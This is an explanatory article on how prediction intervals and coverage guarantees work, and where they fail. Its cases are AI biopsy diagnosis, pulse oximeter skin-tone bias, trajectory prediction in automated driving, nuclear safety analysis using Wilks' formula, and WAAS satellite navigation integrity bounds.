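Most of the improvement comes from the system giving no answer for 175 biopsies, so the benefit depends on how accurately pathologists read them. If pathologists err 2% of the time, a rate that Olsson and colleagues cite, the combined total is four or five errors instead of 14. The real total would probably be higher because the system leaves them the harder cases.

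The calibration set was also too small to guarantee 99.9%. Just as a 99% interval requires 99 calibration cases, a 99.9% guarantee requires 999, and here it requires that many of both benign and cancerous biopsies. The set had 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies, enough to guarantee about 99.8% and 99.7%. The test results can't confirm 99.9% either, because one error in 794 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, and biopsies from the same man are not independent.

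Grading a cancer's severity is harder, because experts often disagree. The AI alone gave a different grade from the reference pathologist in 33% of cancers. Prediction sets with 80% nominal coverage left out his grade in 18% of cases, close to the expected 20%, but 43% of the sets listed more than one grade. On another 87 biopsies, which 23 specialists had graded independently, the 80% sets included 83% of the specialists' votes. A set with several grades may therefore reflect disagreement among experts about the right grade, which more calibration data will not remove.

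### A new scanner and unusual tissue

The guarantee depends on new biopsies resembling the calibration set. Olsson and colleagues tested this with 449 biopsies scanned on two different machines. When they trained the system on images from one machine and tested it on images from the other, the prediction sets missed the right diagnosis more often than the guarantee allows. Coverage was correct when the training and test images came from the same machine. The tissue was identical, so the scanner alone caused the failure. Coverage also failed on biopsies from two other hospital laboratories, in Stockholm and Stavanger, Norway.

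A hospital can notice such a failure quickly. A standard statistical test that compares new predictions with those from the calibration set needed 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the changes of laboratory. Repairing the failure takes much longer, because restoring a 99.9% guarantee for the hospital's own scanner and laboratory requires at least 999 biopsies of each kind with known diagnoses. Small hospitals would take longest to collect them.

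Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, including harmless growths that look like cancer. The AI alone got 44 wrong (25%). With prediction sets, it made three errors (2%) and left 143 biopsies (80%) to a pathologist. It gave a single diagnosis for only two of the 108 benign biopsies, and it called both cancer.

Prediction sets thus make patients with unusual tissue much safer, but these patients get almost no benefit from automation. If such cases are rare, the overall share of cases sent to pathologists hardly reflects this, so hospitals should count these cases separately.

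### What a pulse oximeter's accuracy figure means

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen, a hospital bed or certain drugs. A test of arterial blood is more accurate, but it is painful and slow.

Manufacturers usually state accuracy as a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the device's readings and blood-sample measurements. Typical figures are 2 to 3 percentage points. If errors are normal and centred on zero, "±3%" means that the true level is within three points of the reading 68% of the time, though a nurse might take it to mean always. The 95% range is ±5.9 points, so a reading of 92% is compatible with a true level from about 86% to 98%.

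For some patients the errors are not centred on zero. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. When the oximeter read 92–96%, which doctors generally find reassuring, blood samples taken at about the same time showed a true level below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

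Other studies have found the same pattern, with gaps of different sizes. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a study by Henry and colleagues of more than 26,000 intensive care patients, most of them White. Oximeters missed low oxygen in 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports that oximeters missed low oxygen in 5.8% of readings from White children and 9.6% from Black children.

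The children's results show that a small bias can have a large effect. On average, the oximeters read 3.5 points too high in White children and 4.3 points too high in Black children, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points in both groups. If errors are normal, the extra 0.8 points would raise the miss rate from 5.8% to 7.9%. The rest of the gap could be chance, because the study included only 183 Black children.

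*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that oximeter readings in US veterans' hospitals had a larger bias and were less consistent in Black patients than in White patients. An earlier normal reading that matched a blood sample gave some assurance that later normal readings would be right for White patients, but less assurance for Black patients. An interval designed for the average patient would be centered in the wrong place and too narrow for Black patients.

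### How one accuracy figure hides a group

Suppose 85% of the people in an accuracy test have light skin, and the sensor's errors for them average zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For the other 15%, who have dark skin, the sensor reads 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The root-mean-square error for the whole group is 2.7 points, within a limit of 3, but for people with dark skin alone it is 3.6 points.

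At a reading of 92%, the chance that the true level is below 88% is then about 5% for a patient with light skin and 25% for one with dark skin. To give both the same protection, a doctor would have to act at readings below about 95% for patients with dark skin. Using that threshold for everyone would also protect patients with dark skin, but many patients with light skin would get unnecessary oxygen or blood tests.

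The 15% share is realistic. In 2013, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that at least 15% of the people in a test, and no fewer than two, have dark skin. A test with ten people could meet this recommendation with only two dark-skinned people, which is far too few to measure a separate bias with any precision.

### Delayed treatment and the regulator's response

Missing a low oxygen level matters most when treatment depends on a cutoff. During the pandemic, doctors gave some COVID-19 drugs only to patients whose oxygen had fallen below a set level. Fawzy and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated oxygen more in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients with COVID-19 than in White patients. Doctors were also slower to recognise that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment, and sometimes never recognised it.

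The evidence of harm to health is weaker than the evidence of measurement error. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with undetected low oxygen do worse than others. But few studies had examined whether the effects differ by race, and they used different methods and outcomes. According to the review, the evidence suggests that Black patients with undetected low oxygen receive worse treatment than White patients in the same position, but it is too weak for firm conclusions. Very sick patients are also more likely both to have inaccurate readings and to die, so part of the link with poor outcomes may not be due to the oximeter.

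Researchers first reported problems with oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter testing in its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Manufacturers would test more people and collect data in the laboratory and from ordinary use. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, they would also record participants' skin tone on a standard colour scale and with an objective measurement. This improves on studies that sort patients by race, since people of the same race can have very different skin tones. The FDA expects that some existing oximeters will meet the new criteria without major changes, and it offers to review their updated labels within 30 days.

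In April 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Manufacturers largely ignored the milder recommendation of 2013. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers searched the public summaries of the FDA's oximeter clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, and found at least one of the terms in only 25% of the summaries since 2016.

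## Automated driving: predicting where other road users will be

Unlike a doctor checking a pulse oximeter, who relies on one interval at a time, an automated car relies on dozens, because it has to predict where every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will be at each moment of the next few seconds.

The car's sensors detect other road users and track their positions. A prediction model uses the last two or three seconds of movement, often together with a map, to forecast each road user's path for the next five to eight seconds. The simplest models assume that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Neural networks learn from recorded traffic how people turn, brake and give way. A driver at a junction may turn or go straight on, so many models produce several possible paths with a probability for each. Others produce a region around each predicted position, the two-dimensional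 counterpart of a prediction interval.

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, treats each region as space the car must not enter at the moment the region applies to. A region predicted for two seconds from now doesn't block the same spot at four seconds, when the cyclist will have moved on.

### Regions that are too small or too large

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist, and the forecast leaves 2.5 metres between them. The model's standard deviation for the cyclist's sideways movement is 1 metre, so its 95% interval extends 1.96 metres to each side. That is within the gap, so the planner goes ahead. Under the model, the chance that the cyclist moves into the car's path is 0.6%. If such intervals cover only 80% of outcomes, the true standard deviation is 1.53 metres, as in the depot example, and the chance is 5%. A correct 95% interval would extend 3 metres to each side,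 and the car would slow down or move over.

If the model instead overstates the spread, the car brakes for cyclists who would have left it plenty of room. In heavy traffic, oversized prediction regions can block every path, so the car stops and stays put. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its software in 2024 over unexpected braking. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the risk as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely behind. A planner therefore can't guard against forecast errors just by widening every prediction region, as a depot with cheap storage can.

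### When every region has to hold at once

For each road user, a car that plans four seconds ahead in half-second steps needs eight prediction regions, one per step, to contain the road user's actual position. The probability that all eight do is their joint coverage, which can be far lower than the coverage of each region.

If each of the eight regions has 95% coverage and the misses are independent, joint coverage is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If no two misses occur in the same scene, at least one region misses in 8 × 5% = 40% of scenes, and joint coverage is 60%. If all eight regions miss in the same scenes, joint coverage is 95%. In real traffic, joint coverage is probably between 66% and 95%, because a car that turns off unexpectedly tends to stay outside its region at every later step.

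The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the steps. To keep the total at 5%, each of the eight regions may miss 5%/8 = 0.625% of the time, so each needs about 99.4% coverage. Joint coverage is then at least 95% by Boole's inequality, whatever the pattern of misses.

Each additional road user adds eight regions. The next table shows what happens to 95% regions as their number grows, and what splitting the allowed error rate equally among them would require. The radius column assumes normally distributed prediction errors with the same spread in every direction. The last column gives the minimum number of calibration scenes conformal prediction needs to produce a finite region.

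| Road users | Joint coverage if misses are independent | Joint coverage at worst | Coverage each region needs | Increase in radius | Calibration scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 60% | 99.4% | 30% | 159 |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 99.7% | 39% | 319 |
| 5 | 13% | 0% | 99.9% | 49% | 799 |

An equal split makes regions wider than necessary when misses tend to coincide. A better method calibrates the whole scene at once. The analyst divides each error by a typical error for that step and road user, takes the largest ratio in each calibration scene, and applies the conformal recipe to those largest ratios. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a single score of this kind for all time steps and road users. Nineteen calibration scenes are enough for a finite 95% region, however many road users there are, and the regions are only as wide as the pattern of misses requires.

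### Coverage on recorded traffic

On motorways, calibrated regions can be both accurate and small. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) forecast vehicles' positions five seconds ahead using highD, which contains drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They sized the regions by conformal prediction with 685 calibration scenes. At a nominal 95%, two versions of their model covered 95.4% and 95.7% of positions, with regions averaging 2.1 and 2.6 metres across.

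Those percentages are averages over separate time steps, so joint coverage for the full five seconds cannot be higher and is probably well below 95%. The calibration and test scenes also came from the same dataset, so it is reasonable to assume they are exchangeable, but there is no such assurance for the scenes a car encounters on the road.

City traffic is harder to predict. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, to test a model that assumes constant speed and direction. Circles with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the vehicle's position six seconds later in 90.1% of cases, but their radius was 24 metres, enough to span most streets.

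Average coverage also depended on the mix of manoeuvres. When the researchers calibrated the circles on vehicles driving straight and tested them on turning vehicles, coverage fell to 66.9%. The circles had a radius of about 20 metres, but covering 90% of turning vehicles required almost 30 metres. A planner relying on these circles would face a 33% miss rate when another vehicle was likely to cross its path.

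Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, because the error of such a simple model depends on how vehicles move, not on the city. Neural networks may adapt less easily, since they also learn local driving habits from their training data.

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested a neural network called DSTIGCN on ETH and UCY, two collections of pedestrian recordings. Across 100 nominal levels, its measured coverage differed from the nominal level by an average of 11 percentage points when they trained and tested it at the same location, and by 20 points when they trained it at other locations.

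An older network, Social-LSTM, undercovered even at familiar locations. Its 99% prediction regions for the next 4.8 seconds contained about 89% of positions on average, so misses were roughly ten times as frequent as claimed. At the worst location, the regions contained 82%.

Few studies report joint coverage. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports it over eight seconds on nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of driving. Its method calibrates each type of situation separately and accounts for how errors at different time steps are related.

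| Situation | Joint coverage at nominal 80% | Average region | Joint coverage at nominal 95% | Average region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Pick-up areas and roundabouts | 84.8% | 41 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Intersections | 83.0% | 303 m² | 95.8% | 1,312 m² |
| Lane changes | 82.7% | 69 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |

At the 95% level, coverage fell short only for lane changes, and only slightly. The size of the regions is a bigger problem. The average intersection region is as large as three basketball courts, so a planner that had to avoid it could hardly enter the intersection. In normal driving, raising nominal coverage from 80% to 95% made the region 18 times as large. If the errors were normally distributed, it would have roughly doubled, so a few very large errors must account for most of its size.

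Shu and colleagues also counted a forecast as successful if the regions around any one of the model's several predicted paths contained the entire true path. A planner benefits from that coverage only if it avoids the regions around all the predicted paths. The researchers concluded that only the first part of a forecast is reliable enough to use, which with 80% regions meant the first 3.9 seconds in normal driving and the first 1.1 seconds at intersections.

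### Why the usual benchmark scores don't test coverage

Most research on trajectory prediction reports neither nominal nor measured coverage. Driving benchmarks usually let a model submit several guesses but score only the best one. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) defines three common measures: the average distance between the closest guess and the true path, the distance between their endpoints, and the miss rate, which is the share of cases in which no guess ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint.

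These scores use information the planner doesn't have, because nobody knows which guess is best until the other road user has moved. Chugh and Dorn's better model, for example, made 80 guesses for each vehicle. The best of the 80 ended 0.33 metres from the true endpoint on average, while the model's average path ended 1.49 metres away. The model's miss rate was 1%, but a planner would get 99% coverage from it only by avoiding a 2-metre circle around the end of each of the 80 paths.

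Best-guess scores also ignore probabilities. Suppose that 30% of drivers at a junction turn left and the rest go straight. One model predicts both paths with the right probabilities. A second predicts the same two paths but gives the left turn a 1% chance. Their best-guess errors are identical, but a planner that used the second model and ignored paths with less than a 5% chance would be unprepared for the 30% of drivers who turn left. Some benchmarks have added a score that takes the stated probability into account. It would distinguish these two models, but it still doesn't measure the coverage of a region.

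A model with a smaller prediction error can be more dangerous. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues retrained several networks so that their claimed coverage would match their measured coverage, then used the original and retrained versions to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. At one location, the original DSTIGCN network had an average error of 1.14 metres and the retrained version 3.25 metres. The robot collided with a pedestrian on 20% of trips with the original and 9% with the retrained version, but trips with the retrained version took about twice as long.

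With 44 trips each, that is nine collisions against four, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four networks and four locations, the published rates imply collisions on about 16% of trips with the original networks and 13% with the retrained ones. Better coverage seems to have helped only modestly overall, and it didn't help at some locations.

### Planning a path with conformal regions

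A planner can also use conformal regions to obtain a guarantee for the whole trip. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, developed a method that much later work builds on:

1. Record many trajectories of other road users. Train a prediction model on some of them and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each future time step, measure the model's error on every calibration trajectory. If a scene has several pedestrians, use the largest error among them.
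3. Choose a permitted failure probability δ for a trip of T steps. For each time step, take the conformal quantile of the errors at the level 1 − δ/T as the region's radius.
4. While driving, forecast everyone's position. Find the best sequence of steering and acceleration that keeps the car away from each predicted position by at least the radius plus a safety distance.
5. Carry out only the first action, observe where everyone has moved, and return to step 4.

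If the car stays at least C + ε metres from a pedestrian's predicted position, and the pedestrian is within C metres of that position, the distance between them is at least ε metres. Because the car replans at every step, only the prediction region for the next step has to contain the pedestrian. Each of the T regions used over the trip misses with probability at most δ/T, so the car keeps its safety distance for the whole trip with probability at least 1 − δ.

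Replanning can also produce better paths. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the average value of the objective function that the planner minimizes was 11% lower with replanning than with a plan fixed at the start.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration trajectories come from the same distribution as the new ones, the planner finds a permitted path at every step, and the car does not change how other people move. The second condition fails if the regions are so large that they leave the car no permitted path.

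Lindemann and colleagues first checked how often the regions contained the pedestrians' actual positions. In the simulation with three pedestrians, all 20 regions did so in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), against a target of 95%. The excess coverage shows how much wider than necessary the regions can be when the allowed error is split equally among them.

The researchers then tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs. That is a good result, but it doesn't strictly test the theorem, because they made some practical changes. Each run had 60 steps, but because they had too few calibration trajectories, they divided the 5% error among only 30, so the limit over a full run is 10%. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each prediction horizon, and they let the planner relax the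 safety-distance constraint when it had no other option.

A 5% failure probability is also very high for a real car. Thirty half-second steps last 15 seconds, so an hour of driving contains 240 such trips, and the theorem would allow an average of 12 failures an hour. Actual failures should be much rarer, since most misses happen where the car isn't going. But to guarantee an average of no more than one failure in 1,000 hours, each step could have at most a one in 7.2 million chance of failing. Conformal prediction would then need at least 7.2 million calibration trajectories, all from the same conditions as the drive.

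### When people react to the car

The condition that the car must not change other people's movements is the hardest to meet. Pedestrians hurry, wait or step back depending on what the car does, which in turn depends on the size of its prediction regions. The calibration trajectories come from people who met a different planner or a human driver, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. Lindemann and colleagues consider the condition approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

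Prediction regions can lose coverage when a car's use of them changes how pedestrians behave. Suppose that larger regions make the car keep farther from pedestrians, who then feel freer to step into the road and become harder to predict. If the regions have a radius of r metres, the radius needed for 95% coverage is 1 + 0.5r metres. Earlier recordings suggest a radius of 1 metre. Once the car uses it, the radius needed becomes 1.5 metres, and if errors are normal, the 1-metre regions cover only 74% of positions. Recalibrating to 1.5 metres raises the radius needed to 1.75 metres. After several more rounds, the radius settles at 2 metres and coverage returns to 95%.

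*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this effect endogenous distribution shift and handles it similarly. Its method repeatedly collects trajectories, recalibrates the regions and drives with the new ones, smoothing the changes between rounds until the regions settle. In the example, they settle because the pedestrians react mildly. If the necessary radius were 1 + 1.2r, each round would require larger regions than the last, until the car could no longer move.

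The early rounds also pose a practical problem because the prediction regions fall short of their nominal coverage until they settle. Developers can run the rounds in a simulator to avoid putting real pedestrians at risk, but the final coverage then depends on whether simulated pedestrians react to a car as real ones do.

Another approach is to make the regions large enough to allow for a limited change in behaviour. *When Environments Shift* does this for new driving environments, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines it with repeated updates of the planner. In the nuScenes experiment, a stricter calibration rule and an extra allowance of 8 metres raised coverage of turning vehicles from 66.9% to 91.8%, but increased the radius from 20 to 31 metres. The developer also has to know in advance how large the change could be, because too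 small an allowance leaves the car unprotected and too large a one brings back the freezing problem.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

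The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. But it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to investigators' findings quoted in *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News). It first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. The investigators explained that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The system did not identify the imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports.

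The operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to step in, also failed by looking away from the road for an extended period. But the sensors had supplied enough information for a better forecast. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### The Cruise crash with an articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car mispredicted the bus's motion. The car saw both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus then slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and pull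 the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

According to The Robot Report, the car hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour. Claims Journal (2023) reports that nobody was hurt and the car had moderate damage. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January and installed a correction two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise knew of no other collision from the same cause.

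Neither record includes a prediction interval or region, so the two crashes show the harm a wrong forecast can cause but cannot be used to measure undercoverage. They also do not show how often the same systems predicted correctly. Good average coverage would not have ruled out either crash, because a model can miss every rare crossing or hidden vehicle and still have nearly the same average coverage.

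## Fields that already certify intervals: nuclear safety, satellite navigation and glucose monitors

In a few fields, a regulator requires proof of an interval's coverage before anyone may rely on the interval. Reactor operators must show how hot the fuel could get in an accident. Navigation services must show how far an aircraft may be from its displayed position, and makers of glucose monitors must show how closely their readings match a blood test. The permitted failure rates range from nearly a third of glucose readings to one aircraft approach in ten million, so the evidence required also differs.

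### Nuclear safety: 95% coverage with 95% confidence

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up, even though the chain reaction has stopped. The fuel is held in thin metal tubes called cladding. When the tubes get very hot, they react with steam, which releases more heat and makes them brittle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore limits the peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C).

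Operators simulate pipe breaks because they can't break pipes in working reactors to collect data. At first, US rules made them use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In 1988, a revised NRC rule let them use a realistic model and add a statistical allowance for uncertainty. The rule requires "a high level of probability" that the temperature stays below the limit, but it doesn't give a number. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) explains that Germany requires a probability of at least 95%.

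Many methods that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted meet the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes lie below a safety limit. These outcomes are counted per accident, not per year of operation. If a given reactor had the accident being analyzed once in 10,000 years, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in 200,000 years.

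A limit with this property is a one-sided tolerance interval. Its true coverage falls below 95% in at most 5% of samples, compared with about 44% for conformal limits based on 99 calibration cases.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Analysts usually find the limit with a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's starting power, run the simulation and record the peak temperature. After n independent runs, they take the highest of these temperatures as the limit.

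This limit is too low only if all n runs fall below the true 95% quantile. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that they all do is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that must be at most 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The analyst therefore needs 59 runs. This number doesn't depend on how the temperatures are distributed or how many inputs are uncertain. Raising the coverage to 99% at the same 95% confidence requires 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping 95% coverage requires 90 runs.

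The analyst can also discard the highest temperature and use the second highest. That limit is too low if no run, or exactly one run, exceeds the true 95% quantile. The condition becomes

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest n that satisfies it is 93.

The extra 34 runs are worthwhile because the highest of 59 values is usually far above the quantile it is meant to bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) compared the two for a normal distribution in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. The true 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the limit from 59 runs was 2.313 above it, or 41% further from the mean.

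This caution puts an operator at a disadvantage when a sound design fails. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) treats the comparison of a tolerance limit with a safety limit as a statistical test. The next table gives the chance that a design passes.

| True share of simulated accidents below the safety limit | Passes with 59 runs, none above | Passes with 93 runs, at most one above |
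|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 97% | 17% | 23% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 99.6% |

A design that stays below the limit in 97% of cases meets the criterion but usually fails the test. To be fairly sure of passing, the operator needs a design that stays below it in far more than 95% of cases, so the plants that pass are generally safer than the criterion requires.

This holds only if the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance. A design with exactly 95% coverage has a 4.8% chance of passing one set of 59 runs. If the operator could try ten fresh sets and submit the best one, the chance would be 39%. An analyst who sees one bad result in 59 runs and only then decides on 93 runs also weakens the test.

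The same calculation can be applied to several limits at once. US rules also limit how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen forms. If all 59 runs meet every limit, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of simulated accidents would meet them all, regardless of how the quantities depend on one another.

### When the simulator is wrong

The 59 outcomes come from a computer program, so the proof depends on the accuracy of the program and of the ranges that analysts chose for its inputs. Suppose the program gives temperatures 100°C too low in every run and its highest result is 1,150°C. The design passes because that result is below the limit, although the real temperature would be 1,250°C, which is above it. Running the program 5,900 times would not remove the error.

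According to the NRC, Mark Edward Leyse alleged in a petition that two formulas for the reaction between hot cladding and steam were not cautious enough, and neither was the 2,200°F limit itself. If a formula underestimates the heat from this reaction, running the analysis more times will not reveal the error, so the NRC has to judge such claims from laboratory experiments.

An operator whose analysis fails can change the design, restrict the reactor's power or improve the model. If the operator finds an error after approval that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F (28°C), US rules require it to report the error within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis.

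### Satellite navigation: a bound for every approach

GPS satellites occasionally send wrong clock or orbit data. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter, lists five such faults since 2008, one of which caused an error of over 400 metres. A pilot descending through cloud needs to know at once when the displayed position may be wrong.

The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) checks the satellites from 38 ground stations whose exact positions are known. It sends aircraft corrections along with estimates of how large the remaining errors could be. From these, the aircraft's receiver calculates a protection level, an upper bound on its own position error at that moment. For height, the formula is

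vertical protection level = 5.33σ,

where σ is a cautious standard deviation for the error in height. It combines errors from the satellites' clocks and orbits, the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere), the lower atmosphere and the receiver.

The factor of 5.33 follows from the permitted risk. The error may exceed its bound in at most one approach in ten million, and WAAS allots 98% of that risk, or 9.8 in 100 million, to vertical errors. This is the probability that a normal variable lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from its mean. If σ is 6 metres, the protection level is 32 metres, whereas a 95% interval would extend only 12 metres in each direction.

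The receiver compares this bound, called the protection level, with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the procedure. For approaches down to 200 feet above the ground, the limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the pilot may not use WAAS for that approach, even if the actual error is tiny.

If a bound stops being valid, WAAS and its European counterpart, EGNOS, have six seconds to warn the pilot. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* explains that 5.2 of those seconds are for EGNOS itself and 0.8 are for the aircraft's display. Aircraft have more room for error at cruising altitude, where an early European Space Agency table of requirements allows up to five minutes.

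Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, stress that the limit of one in ten million applies to each approach, not to an average. WAAS cannot offset weaker protection at one airport with extra margin for aircraft hundreds of miles away, or a bad hour with good performance during the rest of the day.

This requires conditional coverage, except that engineers may average over a danger that is rare and that nobody can predict or observe. Storms in the ionosphere are certain to occur, so the bound must hold during them. But the short period between a storm's onset and its detection is rare and random, so engineers may take its low probability into account.

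### A chart with no misses

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares position errors with their bounds, called protection levels, every second at its ground stations, where it knows the true position. It plots the results on a triangle chart, with the error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal are successes because the protection level exceeds the error, and points below it are potentially dangerous misses.

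The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) found no integrity failures from October to December 2025, and there have been none since WAAS opened to the public in August 2000. An integrity failure is an error that exceeds its bound and that WAAS does not correct within 6.2 seconds. At the station with the narrowest margin, Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, the horizontal error never exceeded 38% of its bound that quarter. ESSP operates the European system, and its *EGNOS Monthly Performance Report* (2026) found no failures in August 2026 and errors below about a third of their bounds.

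The bounds are very wide for everyday conditions because they have to protect against events that almost never appear in the record. In Kansas City, 95% of vertical errors were below about 1 metre, while the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level was about 20 metres. In a weather forecast, this would be extreme overcoverage.

### Why the record cannot prove one in ten million

Wilks's arithmetic shows how much data a direct proof would need. To show with 95% confidence that at most one approach in ten million fails, n independent approaches must all succeed, where

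(1 − 0.0000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The answer is about 30 million. For small failure rates, the required number is always about three divided by the rate.

WAAS treats an approach as lasting 150 seconds, so a station observes about 210,000 such periods a year, and 38 stations would observe 30 million in less than four years. But the periods are not independent, because reflected signals can disturb a station's measurements for ten minutes or more, and a satellite fault or a storm can affect many stations at once. The count also averages over all conditions. If severe storms were present 1% of the time, directly proving that the bounds hold during storms would take a hundred times as long, even with independent periods.

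A fault can also be present when a chart shows no misses. Walter and colleagues give an example with eight satellites in view. An error of 25 metres in the distance to one satellite shifts the calculated height by only 4 metres, well within the protection level of 33.3 metres. If the receiver loses a different satellite, it relies much more on the faulty one. The height error then grows to 50 metres, but the protection level rises only to 48.6 metres.

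They repeated this with 3,724 simulated satellite arrangements. With every satellite in use, all errors stayed within their bounds and the chart looked safe. When they removed one satellite from each arrangement, the same faults produced an obviously unsafe chart. WAAS therefore checks the satellites' individual signals as well as the positions calculated from them.

### Bounding the tails and watching for faults

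The certification relies on engineering where the record is insufficient. One problem is that most navigation errors look normally distributed, but the tails are heavier than a normal distribution's because conditions vary.

Walter and colleagues illustrate this with 2,900 simulated errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and another 100 that have a standard deviation of 2. If an analyst overlooks the mixture and uses the overall standard deviation of 1.05, a 95% interval still covers 95.1% of errors. But errors exceed a limit set at 5.33 standard deviations about 1.7 times in 10,000, nearly 1,800 times the permitted rate.

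WAAS engineers deal with this by inflating σ until a normal distribution bounds the real errors under the worst conditions they must allow for. In the example, they could use a standard deviation of 2 for every case. WAAS broadcasts bounds about three times as wide as fault-free conditions would require.

Engineers also draw up threat models, which describe each possible fault, how large its effects could be and how often it occurs. They assign each fault a share of the total permitted risk. Risks this small are hard to judge by intuition. A century has about 877,000 hours, so a fault that happens once a century has about a one in 900,000 chance of starting in any given hour, which is more than ten times a risk of one in ten million.

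Automatic monitors then check for these faults by comparing the satellites' signals with the known positions of the ground stations. When they find a fault, they widen the bounds or exclude a satellite. If the ionosphere no longer fits the usual model, WAAS treats this as a storm and raises the affected bounds to a preset high level.

The threat models are a weak point because nobody can prove that they include every threat. In late 1999, concerns about the original WAAS design led the FAA to set up a panel of specialists from government, industry and universities. In its first two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to meet the safety requirements. The FAA did not approve WAAS for safety-critical use until July 2003.

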